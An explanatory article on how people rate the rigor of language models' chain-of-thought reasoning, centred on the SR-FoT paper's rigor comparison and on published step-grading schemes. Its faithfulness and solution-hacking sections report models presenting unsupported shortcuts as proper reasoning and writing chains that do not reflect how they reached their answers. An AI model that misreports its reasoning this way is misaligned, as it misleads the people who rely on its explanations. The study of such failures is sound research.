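# Manual rigor ratings of chain-of-thought reasoning: defining, sampling, scoring and comparing

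## What is being rated, and how it differs from a right answer

Manual rigor rating evaluates a language model by having people read the reasoning it writes before its answer and judge whether each step is sound. The more common evaluation only compares final answers with reference answers and counts the matches. The two can disagree because a model may reach the right answer through unsound steps or, occasionally, follow sound steps to an answer that does not match the reference.

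A chain of thought, or chain, is the series of intermediate steps a language model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt first showed the model a similar problem with its solution. When that solution gave only the answer, the model answered 27. When the solution included the steps, the model also wrote out its steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

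Only the prompt differed between the two runs. A prompting method is a fixed way of instructing a model to reason. It may be a few solved problems placed before the question, as here, an instruction such as "think step by step", or a sequence of prompts that take the model through stages. Many newer models write long chains without such prompting because their developers trained them to, but researchers still propose prompting methods and claim that these make models reason better.

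The usual evidence for such a claim is answer accuracy, the share of questions whose final answer matches the reference answer, regardless of the steps. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) consider accuracy insufficient because a correct answer can follow incorrect steps. A rigor rating is based on the steps. A chain is rigorous when every step meets the criteria the researchers have set, with no factual error and no self-contradiction (a conflict between two statements in one chain). The rigor rate is the share of graded chains judged rigorous.

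### Valid steps and sound steps

The criteria borrow two terms from logic. An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: all toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; so all toasters are time-travel devices. The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are false. The entry also gives an invalid argument whose premises and conclusion were all true when John Paul II was alive: all popes reside at the Vatican; John Paul II resides at the Vatican; so John Paul II is a pope. It is invalid because the same reasoning would imply that any Swiss Guard who lives at the Vatican is a pope.

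Steps in a chain fail in the same two ways. A step is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are either true or supplied by the question. If a model multiplies 6 by 40, writes 250, and then subtracts 25 to get 225, the subtraction is valid but not sound. Researchers use these terms loosely. Lee and Hockenmaier, for instance, call a step valid if it contains no errors, including wrong calculations, and use a separate term, groundedness, for agreement with the facts in the question.

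### Four combinations of answer and steps

A chain of thought can come with a right or a wrong answer whether or not its steps are sound. For example, if a hall has 6 rows of 40 seats and 25 seats are empty, the right answer for the number of seats taken is 215.

| Final answer | Steps | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Sound | 6 × 40 = 240 seats. 240 − 25 = 215 taken. Answer: 215 |
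| Right | Unsound | 6 × 40 = 250 seats. 250 − 25 = 215 taken. Answer: 215 |
| Wrong | Unsound | 6 × 40 = 240 seats. 240 + 25 = 265 taken. Answer: 265 |
| Wrong | Sound | 6 × 40 = 240 seats. 240 − 25 = 215 taken. Answer: 251 |

Scoring by answer accuracy gives full credit to both chains that end in 215 and none to the chain whose only fault is a pair of swapped digits. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same fourfold scheme and describes both mismatches: arithmetic errors that cancel out, and a correct derivation followed by a miscopied answer.

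*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of the time on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. The models answered in numbered steps, producing 237 chains. Physicists annotated 174 of the chains, two language models annotated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the 237 chains, 130 had a right answer and no false step, 24 had a right answer but at least one false step, and the remaining 83 all had a wrong answer and at least one false step. Answer accuracy on this set is therefore 65%, and the rigor rate, if a chain passes when it contains no false step, is 55%.

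In 22 of the 24 mismatches, the chain contained a false step but still gave a proper argument for its answer. In eight of these the false step belonged to an exploratory branch or the model repaired it later, in seven it was a side remark, and in seven it was a slip in calculation or algebra that didn't affect the answer. The other two chains lacked a proper argument. In one of them the model had to say whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. It correctly answered "lowers", but argued from a fall in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. If a harmless false statement counts against a chain, there are 24 failures here; otherwise there are two.

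Logic explains the empty combination of sound reasoning and a wrong answer. A sound deductive argument always has a true conclusion (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so a wrong answer after sound deductive steps must have a cause outside the argument, such as a copying slip or a faulty answer key. Yeadon and colleagues judged the supplied reference answer incorrect or unphysical for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. They corrected the key and dropped questions with more than one defensible answer, so their chains were unlikely to show this combination. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade reasoning steps, has no such cases because its builders discarded every solution that annotators had passed but whose final answer did not match the reference.

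Right answers with bad steps are much more common on hard problems than on easy ones. In 2022 Wei and colleagues read 50 chains with right answers to grade-school word problems and found that only two were right by coincidence. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues looked for what they call solution hacking, which is reaching a right answer by guessing, search or enumeration instead of the derivation the problem asks for. Their detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Among right answers to the harder problems, the share ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%, depending on the model.

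Ren and colleagues used a panel of language models as the detector and checked it against expert labels on 300 solutions. The panel missed 39% of the hacks that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Because misses outnumbered false alarms in that sample, the team treated their reported hack rates as lower bounds. But at those error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions were true hacks, so the rates at the low end of the range may well be too high.

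Hacking also differs from unsoundness. One problem in the study is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The study counts this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so if the primality tests and multiplication are correct, the match proves the answer, and a rater judging only soundness would have to pass the chain.

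### When deduction is too strict

Much good reasoning is not deductive. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* describes an inductive argument as one whose premises provide some grounds for the conclusion without guaranteeing it. One of the worked examples that Wei and colleagues gave their models is inductive. The question is whether it is plausible that João Moutinho caught a screen pass in the NFC championship. The example's chain of thought answers no, because Moutinho is a soccer player and the NFC championship is part of American football. Those premises don't rule out a soccer player who changed sports, but they make the conclusion very likely, which is enough to answer a question about plausibility.

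In another of their examples, the reasoning is that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimeter, which is less than water's, and thus would float. This omits the premise that things less dense than water float in it. Logicians call such an argument an enthymeme. One definition in *Enthymemes* (2006) is an argument that is invalid as written but becomes valid once one adds premises too obvious to state. Nearly all everyday explanation works like this, and a chain that stated every such premise would be unreadable.

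A rater who insisted on strict deduction would fail both examples. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) defines that standard as "hard soundness", under which earlier claims must entail every derived claim with certainty, and notes that model-written chains often do not meet it. Yeadon and colleagues chose a looser rule for physics, under which a plausible but unsupported claim is not an error merely because its justification is incomplete, though this rule would be far too lenient for a mathematical proof.

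Sorting steps into deductive and inductive before grading them may not help much either. Shanahan (2022), in *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*, reviews the proposals for distinguishing the two, finds problems with each, and considers dropping the distinction and applying standards of evaluation directly. A rater would then ask how much support the task requires and whether the step has it. Soundness in the logician's sense guarantees a true conclusion, but a step that only has to make its conclusion likely gives no such guarantee, so a chain with true premises and good reasoning can still end in a wrong answer.

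### Rigor and faithfulness

A rigor rating is a judgment about the text of a chain, and it leaves open whether that text describes how the model arrived at its answer. A chain that does is called faithful, and a chain can be a flawless argument without being faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from prompt to answer, one through the chain and one that bypasses it. The model may take the second route even when the chain contains everything the answer needs. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) notes that a fully consistent chain looks the same whether the model reasoned step by step or explained its answer afterwards, so more careful reading can't show which route the model took. To find out, researchers have to change something and observe the effect.

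The word "faithful" is easy to misread. Lee and Hockenmaier found it used both for chains that agree with the question and their own earlier steps, and for chains that agree with the model's internal process. *GRACE* (2026) reports that 49.5% of chains with at least one "unfaithful" step still reach the right answer. It uses the word in the first sense, so its finding is about something close to soundness.

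Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, studied the internal-process meaning in two ways. One was to put 4,834 pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions, ten times each, to 15 production models and a pretrained baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and one of its chains gave a sound argument from the two hemispheres. When the places were swapped, the correct answer was yes, but the model still answered no in 126 of 200 runs, in one case arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A rater who saw only the hemisphere argument would rightly pass it, but the reversal suggests that the model's answers came partly from a leaning toward "no". The share of pairs with this pattern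 ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. The study does not rule out a more ordinary cause, that the model recalls different facts when a question is reworded.

The other approach used problems from the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. The team gave six models 215 problems whose answers are difficult to guess, and examined only the chains that reached the right answer. Language models picked out the steps the written argument depended on and checked each against eight yes-or-no questions; the researchers then reviewed the flagged chains by hand. They were looking for illogical shortcuts, which are plainly invalid steps presented as proper reasoning. In one chain, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single case of an equation, found that it failed, and wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out all the others.

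| Model | Right answers, of 215 | Share with an illogical shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 69 | 18.84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 114 | 4.39% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3.70% |
| DeepSeek R1 (a thinking model) | 172 | 1.16% |

The counts behind these percentages are small, about 13 chains in the top row and two in the bottom one. The shortcuts are primarily failures of rigor, and a competent rater should catch them. To argue that they are also unfaithful, Arcuschin and colleagues showed the steps to the same models in a fresh conversation, and the strongest models classed them as illogical. The reversed questions are better evidence that a chain can be rigorous without being faithful, because the written reasoning in those chains can be faultless.

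In a larger test, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran 14 models on four sets of medical exam questions, then edited the questions by changing a patient's age or sex, negating a symptom, or replacing "acute" with "chronic". For the 11 open models, whose chains they could read, 72.9% of the edits changed neither the chain nor the answer. Given a question about *chronic* mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a chain about the acute kind and recommended the same drug as it had for the original question.

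An unchanged answer proves little here, since two clinicians who checked 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The chain's failure to reflect the edit is more informative. A new fact might influence the chain without being repeated in it, but two further tests do not depend on wording. Corrupting the chain partway through barely changed accuracy for most of the 14 models, and in nine open models, asking for a chain typically brought no gain over asking for the answer directly. Xu and colleagues call such chains decorative, which they note is a weaker claim than calling them unfaithful. A decorative chain does not drive the answer, but it may still correctly describe what does. The open models are small, at 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the 72.9% figure may not hold for the largest systems.

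*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between unfaithfulness and wrong answers across models and datasets, so measuring one can't reliably stand in for measuring the other. Faithfulness is also hard to measure on its own. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which different measures of it gave divergent results on the same data.

### What a rigor rating is for

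People rate rigor for three main purposes, and faithfulness matters differently for each. One is to judge explanations. A clinician who reads a model's rationale wants to know whether it would justify the diagnosis. The clinician can learn this from a rigor rating even if the rationale did not produce the diagnosis, but the rating cannot show what did.

Rigor ratings can also test the claim that a prompting method improves reasoning, where accuracy alone can mislead. Ren and colleagues tried prompts that forbid shortcuts and let the model decline to answer. Under the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both right and free of hacking fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, so accuracy alone would overstate the loss of ability. The SR-FoT paper (AAAI 2025) made the more common claim that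 its prompting method produces more rigorous chains than a rival method, and supported it with manual ratings.

The last purpose is to check training data. Developers use scores for individual steps to train models by reinforcement learning, as Lee and Hockenmaier describe. Developers also train automatic graders on steps labeled for correctness. If they keep every chain with a right answer, they also keep the faulty steps in some of those chains. Faithfulness hardly matters for this use, because the new model learns from the text regardless of what process produced it.

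Whatever the purpose, researchers have to make several decisions, and the early ones constrain the rest. They have to write down what makes a step sound for the task, where one step ends and the next begins, and how verdicts on steps combine into a verdict on the chain. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) adds a separate check on whether the chain establishes its answer, because sound steps may fail to do so if a premise is missing between them. Researchers then choose whether to grade all chains or only those with right answers, who will grade them, and what the raters may see. When comparing two rigor rates, they need to ask whether chance could account for the gap, and then whether something other than rigor could, such as the length or layout of the chains. They also have to decide how much of the reading a machine grader or a formal proof checker can take over.

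## One published rigor comparison from start to finish

The rigor analysis in the SR-FoT paper takes up one paragraph and one table, but it involved nearly all of these decisions. *SR-FoT* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a prompting method called the Syllogistic-Reasoning Framework of Thought and tests it mainly by answer accuracy. The manual ratings compare this method with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

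### The method under test

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. The major premise is a general rule, and the minor premise is a fact that brings a particular case under that rule. In the paper's example, all human beings will die, Socrates is a human being, so Socrates will die. Wan and colleagues argue that ordinary chains can lack rigor because they are often not strict deductions. They expect a model that works through a syllogism to make fewer false statements and answer better, but they do not claim that the method guarantees a rigorous chain.

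SR-FoT uses five prompts in a fixed order. Each prompt includes only some of the text from the earlier stages, plus a few worked examples. In the table, "context" means whatever comes with the question, such as a passage or a set of answer options.

| Prompt | Text included | Invented example of the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Explain the question | Question, context | We need to know what kind of animal an octopus is and whether such animals have backbones. |
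| 2. State a general rule (major premise) | Question, context, explanation | No mollusk has a backbone. |
| 3. Ask for the missing fact | Question, context, major premise | Is an octopus a mollusk? |
| 4. Supply the fact (minor premise) | Question from stage 3, context | An octopus is a mollusk. |
| 5. Draw the conclusion | Original question, both premises | An octopus has no backbone. Answer: no |

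The fourth prompt leaves out the original question because Wan and colleagues thought it would distract the model from the narrower one. The fifth prompt leaves out the context, so the model cannot check the passage for any details missing from the premises.

To test these choices, the team varied the prompts on DeepSeek-V2, a larger open model. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.7% when they added the original question to the fourth prompt, and to 92.4% when they removed the context from the third. Dropping whole stages had a larger effect on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy was 91.8% with all five stages, 90.9% without the major premise and 90.4% without the explanation. Two other variants, one with no minor premise and one that did everything in a single prompt, scored 87.7% and 89.8%, but the two scores are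 swapped between two of the paper's tables, so it is unclear which variant got which.

All of these tests measured accuracy. The team did not rate the rigor of the reduced versions, so even if SR-FoT produces more rigorous chains, there is no evidence about which stage is responsible.

### The definition of "rigorous"

Wan and colleagues call a chain rigorous if every intermediate step, from the first to the final answer, is "correct and logically progressive, without any factual inconsistencies or self-inconsistencies". A single bad step therefore fails the chain, even if that step matters little.

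The requirement that steps be correct could apply to what a step states or to how it follows from earlier steps. The requirement also fits some SR-FoT outputs poorly. The third prompt produces a question, which can't be true or false, so a rater could only judge whether it was useful to ask. The team's separate error analysis has a category for bad questions at this stage, so they evidently thought such a step could fail, but their definition of rigor doesn't say how to judge one.

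"Logically progressive" is more ambiguous. It most naturally means that each step follows from what came before, which would make it a requirement of validity. It could also mean that each step has to bring the argument closer to an answer, in which case a chain could fail for restating the question or adding a true but irrelevant remark. The difference matters for the comparison because SR-FoT always begins by explaining the question.

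The ban on factual inconsistencies overlaps with the requirement that steps be correct, and it does not specify which facts count. A step may agree with the passage but be false in the world, or the reverse. The paper's description of its method is unclear on this point. The main text allows the major premise to come from the context or from the model's built-in knowledge, but the printed prompt requires the context to contain or support it. The definition does not settle whether a rater should accept a true premise that the model recalled from training but the context does not support.

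In the paper, "self-inconsistency" means self-contradiction. The ordinary chain in the paper's printed example, about rhyming words, contains one. The term is unrelated to majority voting (sampling several chains and keeping the most common answer), which the paper also tests under a similar name. This clause is the easiest to apply because a rater needs only the chain.

### The ratings

Wan and colleagues drew 50 cases at random from each of three datasets. Each case had one chain from each of two prompting methods, and they gave every chain a yes-or-no verdict, for a total of 300 verdicts. All the chains came from GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. The third dataset, BoolQ, has yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage.

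The accuracy figures below come from much larger question sets: 2,224 for ScienceQA, 2,290 for StrategyQA and 3,270 for BoolQ. They are also for GPT-3.5-turbo, with one chain per question.

| Dataset | Rigorous chains of 50, SR-FoT | Rigorous chains of 50, ordinary | Answer accuracy, SR-FoT | Answer accuracy, ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceQA | 41 (82%) | 38 (76%) | 87.4% | 86.9% |
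| StrategyQA | 46 (92%) | 44 (88%) | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| BoolQ | 48 (96%) | 40 (80%) | 81.7% | 79.4% |

SR-FoT has the higher rigor rate on every dataset, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the method makes reasoning more rigorous. In total, 135 of its 150 chains passed, compared with 122 of the 150 ordinary chains. BoolQ accounts for eight of the 13 extra passes. On StrategyQA, the methods differ by two passing chains, so two changed verdicts could erase the difference. The team reports no significance test for any of these differences.

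The gaps in rigor rate (4 to 16 percentage points) are much wider than the gaps in accuracy (0.5 to 2.3 points). That could mean that SR-FoT mostly repairs reasoning that would have led to the right answer anyway, or that the ratings overstate its advantage. The table is consistent with both explanations. On BoolQ, the SR-FoT rigor rate is well above the answer accuracy, so it is important to know which chains the team considered for grading.

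SR-FoT also uses more computation than an ordinary chain, calling the model five times instead of once. Taking a majority vote over ten ordinary chains raised accuracy on BoolQ to 82.8%, slightly above that of a single SR-FoT chain. SR-FoT with the same kind of vote reached 85.0%. The rigor table includes neither voting method.

Wan and colleagues also measured accuracy on two open models, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen1.5-32B-Chat. SR-FoT beat ordinary prompting on all three datasets with both models. The largest gain was 3.2 points, on ScienceQA with DeepSeek-V2. Wan and colleagues did not rate chains from either model for rigor, so their claim about rigor is based only on GPT-3.5-turbo.

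GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. *ORACLE* (Yang, Wan and Wang, 2026) later tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Llama scored 90.5% on ScienceQA and 85.0% on BoolQ, both above GPT-3.5-turbo's results with either method, and 89.9% on StrategyQA, slightly below GPT-3.5-turbo's results. The two studies may not have used exactly the same questions, but the rigor rates in the table are clearly a poor guide to what models can do now. The GPT-3.5-turbo study matters here for its procedure, which researchers could apply to any model.

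### Where the wrong answers came from

In a separate analysis, Wan and colleagues took 50 wrong answers that SR-FoT gave on each dataset, again with GPT-3.5-turbo, and sorted them by the stage that failed. At the accuracies above, SR-FoT gave roughly 280 wrong answers on ScienceQA, 180 on StrategyQA and 600 on BoolQ, so the samples cover about a twelfth to a quarter of the errors.

| Stage that failed | ScienceQA | StrategyQA | BoolQ |
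| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major premise | 13 | 15 | 10 |
| Question asking for the minor premise | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Minor premise | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| Final reasoning | 9 | 16 | 16 |

In 86 of the 150 cases, the fault was in one of the two premises. In 41, it was in the final reasoning, even though that stage is closest to a textbook syllogism. These two groups do not correspond exactly to valid but unsound arguments and invalid ones. For ScienceQA, the team says the main difficulty is extracting "suitable" minor premises, and an unsuitable premise may be true but irrelevant.

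The table lists exactly one failed stage for each wrong answer. But the stages depend on each other. A false major premise can lead to a bad question, which then leads to a useless minor premise. Wan and colleagues do not say whether they blamed the earliest fault or the most damaging one. The table also has no category for a poor explanation at the first stage, or for a sound chain marked wrong because the reference answer was faulty.

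Sorting errors by stage is still more informative than a yes-or-no verdict, because it shows which part of the method needs work. On ScienceQA, that is the minor premise. On StrategyQA, three of the four stages have error counts within two of each other, so their order means little. But the analysis can't support the comparison with ordinary prompting, because the team didn't sort errors in ordinary chains, which have no matching stages.

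### What the paper leaves out

A reader who wanted to repeat the rigor ratings would need several facts that the main text does not contain:

- How many people graded the chains, and who they were. If the authors did it themselves, they knew which result they hoped for.
- Whether the raters knew which method had produced each chain.
- Whether more than one person read each chain and, if so, how often they agreed.
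- Whether both methods were graded on the same questions. The table's caption mentions fifty cases "using CoT and SR-FoT respectively", which fits either arrangement. With different questions, one method could have drawn an easier set.
- Whether chains with wrong answers were eligible.
- What the raters had in front of them. An SR-FoT chain could mean all five outputs or only the last one, and the raters may or may not have seen the reference answer.

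Wan and colleagues refer readers to supplementary materials for examples of the rigor comparison, but the nine published pages have no appendix and the paper's proceedings page lists no supplement. This broke no rule, because AAAI, whose conference accepted the paper, only encouraged authors to share supplements after acceptance. It treated supplements as an aid to reviewers, who did not have to read them. The supplement might not have explained how the raters worked anyway, since the paper mentions only example cases when it refers to it.

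The README in a public copy of the *SR-FoT* repository explains how to prepare the datasets, generate answers with each method and calculate accuracy. It mentions no manual ratings, rater instructions or graded chains. Someone who ran the scripts could rate the new chains but could not check the original verdicts.

AAAI's requirements may have contributed to the omissions. Its reproducibility checklist for authors has questions about code, random seeds, measures of variation and significance tests, but none about human raters, so an author could complete it without considering who did the grading.

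Papers in the field often give few details about their human evaluations. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long passages of generated text. They checked for 20 details that a reader would need to interpret or repeat the evaluation, and expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of them. They counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it, even if that information was inadequate. Even so, only about half the papers included guidelines for the raters or justified the qualities they asked raters to judge, and very few reported statistical confidence.

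Most papers in that review did, however, report the sample size and at least something about the raters. Wan and colleagues report the sample size and a definition but nothing about the raters, which falls short of even the usual practice. The comparison is inexact because their paper appeared at a general AI conference and rates reasoning steps.

Three of the SR-FoT authors have since used software to check steps. Yang and colleagues had models write steps made of facts and a rule, translated each step into a formal language, and passed it to a symbolic reasoning engine, a program that applies rules to facts mechanically. They did this to select training data, not to compare prompting methods. On ScienceQA, StrategyQA and BoolQ, the engine executed only 20% to 46% of the steps, depending on the model and dataset. A sound step may fail to run because of a faulty translation, and a step that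 runs may still start from a false premise.

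## Writing a definition of a sound step

Under Wan and colleagues' definition of a rigorous chain, raters had to decide for themselves what "correct and logically progressive" meant. A definition is easier to use if it breaks soundness into criteria that raters can check one at a time. Seven criteria are common, and the following invented question can illustrate them all. A museum charges 8 euros per adult and 5 per child, and adds 2 euros per person at weekends. Can two adults and three children always get in for less than 40 euros? They pay 31 euros on a weekday but 41 at a weekend, so the answer is no.

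| Criterion | A step that fails it |
| --- | --- |
| True premises | Wednesday is a weekend day, so the group pays extra on Wednesdays. |
| Support from the question or source text | Children under six get in free. |
| Valid inference | An adult ticket costs more than a child ticket, so on weekdays the two adults pay more than the three children. |
| Correct calculation | On weekdays the children pay 3 × 5 = 18 euros. |
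| No self-contradiction | The extra charge for all four visitors is 8 euros. (The chain has already counted five.) |
| No missing case | The group pays 31 euros on weekdays, so it always pays less than 40. |
| Relevance | Many museums close on Mondays. |

The criteria overlap, since a wrong calculation and a conclusion that ignores a case are both invalid inferences. They still deserve separate lines in the definition because raters find them in different ways. A rater can find a wrong calculation by redoing it. When a case is missing, every sentence before the conclusion may be true, so the rater has to think of what the chain left out.

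The claim about children under six shows why truth and support are separate criteria. Many museums have such a policy, but the question doesn't mention one. The comparison of adult and child tickets has a true conclusion, since the adults pay 16 euros and the children 15, but it is still a bad inference because the price of one ticket doesn't determine the price of several.

### How published schemes divide the criteria

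Published schemes differ most in how they treat facts. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had raters judge facts and logic separately. Their dataset, REVEAL, has 1,002 chains from three language models, with labels for 3,360 steps. In one task, raters took all outside facts as true and marked whether each step was relevant, whether it introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both, and whether any inference was correct. In another, raters compared the facts with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. The team separated the tasks because close reading of a passage and critical thinking about an argument can interfere with each other.

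One of their examples is the question of whether California or Texas has the bigger population. The chain gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, concludes that Texas has more, and answers "Texas". The figure for Texas is wrong, so the step that states it is factually incorrect. The comparison is valid, because 39.53 is more than 39.24, but it is not sound, because it relies on the wrong figure. A rater with a single yes-or-no box could not record that difference.

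The choice of criteria strongly affects the rigor rate. In REVEAL's main set of 1,002 chains, 18.5% contained a logically incorrect step, so the rate would be about 82% on logic alone. But 77.3% contained a factual step that the evidence did not fully support, and only 200 chains passed on both logic and evidence, which would lower the rate to 20%.

The lower figure partly reflects the search for evidence. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 of the steps that their raters had marked unsupported and found that 21 were true. For 13 of these, the retrieved paragraphs were relevant but the rater needed further knowledge, such as which teams play in Spain's La Liga. For six, the search had returned irrelevant text. A good form has separate boxes for unsupported and false claims, because failing to find support for a claim doesn't show that it is false.

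*GRACE* uses a narrower test. A step passes only if each of its claims is directly supported by the documents supplied with the question or follows from them by valid deduction. Outside knowledge counts as a fault, even when it is true. This test suits tasks that require reasoning from a document, and *GRACE* kept only questions that could be answered from the documents. This filter removed 65% and 52% of the questions from two sets of logical reasoning exam questions.

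The same test would make little sense for StrategyQA, whose questions are meant to require facts they don't supply. BoolQ comes with passages, so it is reasonable to require support from the text. A comparison across datasets, like the one by Wan and colleagues, therefore needs to state the source of facts for each dataset.

*GRACE* also gives raters eight categories of error. Four concern evidence: making an unsupported claim, contradicting the text, attaching a fact to the wrong person or thing, and overlooking information that is there. The other four concern reasoning: reversing a cause or condition, misreading an argument, breaking a stated rule, and concluding more than the premises allow. Pairs of trained annotators reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.82 on whether a step passed and 0.75 on the type of error. The list may help graders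 find errors as well as classify them, since two language models acting as graders both became worse at finding faulty steps without it.

Facts and logic are not the only possible division. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, distinguished correctness within a step from correctness given what came before. They split each step into premises and a conclusion, then scored it with a model trained to judge whether one statement entails or contradicts another. The strict score within a step is the probability that its premises entail its conclusion. The score across steps, for a conclusion *c*, is

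1 − max P(*r* contradicts *c*),

where *r* ranges over the statements in the question's context and all earlier conclusions.

The test within a step is stricter than the test across steps, because it requires the conclusion to follow from the premises, not just to be consistent with the earlier text. An invented claim unrelated to the earlier text easily passes the test across steps. In one of their examples, a model explains what keeps the moon in orbit with the step "gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes moon to orbit earth". This contradicts nothing, but it fails the test within a step because it never states the premise that the moon orbits the earth. A rater who may also use the question would probably pass it, since the question presupposes the orbit.

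Prasad and colleagues also score informativeness, which is how much a step raises the log-probability that a trained model assigns to the chain's answer, given the earlier steps. They use the answer the chain reaches even when it is wrong, so a step can score well by making a wrong answer more likely.

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, needed no human judgment at all. They generated questions from small hierarchies of concepts, some of them false or fictional, and had software check each step against the stated premises. Truth in the real world played no part. In one question, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and no carnivore is herbivorous. The task is to decide whether Fae is not herbivorous. Steps receive three labels:

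- **Validity** is whether the step is provable from earlier ones. "Fae is a carnivore" is valid, while "every carnivore is a cat" is not. A stricter version allows only the kind of deduction found in the reference proof.
- **Atomicity** is whether the step takes exactly one deduction. Going directly from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" takes two, so that step is valid but not atomic.
- **Utility** is whether the step belongs to the reference proof. "Fae is a mammal" is true but does nothing to show that Fae is not herbivorous, so Saparov and He label it misleading.

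In their survey, Lee and Hockenmaier sort the field's many terms into four groups: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. Groundedness and validity can apply to the same sentence. For example, a chain's claim that Albert Einstein died in 1965 is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps have established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

A step is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing earlier introduced the 42, even if a reader could work out where it came from. Other authors often treat coherence as part of validity. Terms such as "hallucination" are less clear, because some authors use the word for any nonsensical or unsupported text and others only for claims that the source doesn't support.

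| Scheme | What facts must agree with | What an inference needs | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Wikipedia paragraphs | To follow from earlier steps, with outside facts taken as true | Recorded, but never fails a chain |
| Prasad and colleagues | The question's context and earlier conclusions | To follow from premises in the same step | Separate score |
| Saparov and He | The question, even if fictional | To be provable from earlier steps | Separate label |
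| Lee and Hockenmaier | The question and any supplied evidence | Validity, with coherence judged separately | Separate group (utility) |
| *GRACE* | The supplied documents only | To follow from those documents | Not judged |

### A strict standard for proofs

In competition mathematics, a solution earns full marks only if every step is correct and adequately supported. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned this standard into written instructions for raters. They wanted a hard test for machine graders, but their instructions would also work for comparing the models that write the proofs.

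The team took 80 problems from ten recent competitions and had each of three leading models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) solve every problem once. They discarded some of the output, including solutions with only a few long, dense steps. This left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total.

Fifty-two annotators worked on the solutions, 35 of them with at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through one round of grading and three of review. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63. The annotators were given the official solutions and reminded that other approaches could be valid. They could also use the internet, mathematical software and language models. Before the main work began, the researchers graded three solutions themselves, discussed samples with the annotators and revised the instructions.

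Under the instructions, a step is correct if its calculations are right and its conclusions follow from the problem and earlier correct steps, so a step that builds on a mistake also fails. The more distinctive rules cover what a proof leaves out.

When a step cites a theorem, the annotator has to confirm that the problem meets all the theorem's conditions and that the step applies the result correctly. For example, a continuous function on a closed interval always has a maximum. A step that used this theorem to claim that 1/*x* has a maximum for *x* between 0 and 1, with 0 excluded, would fail, because the interval isn't closed and the function grows without limit as *x* approaches 0.

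Models also often write that one case follows "by a similar argument" to another. The annotator then checks whether the assumptions behind the earlier result hold in the new case and whether the earlier reasoning carries over. If both do, the step passes. Under this rule, the argument must work, but the model can leave some of it unwritten for the annotator to fill in.

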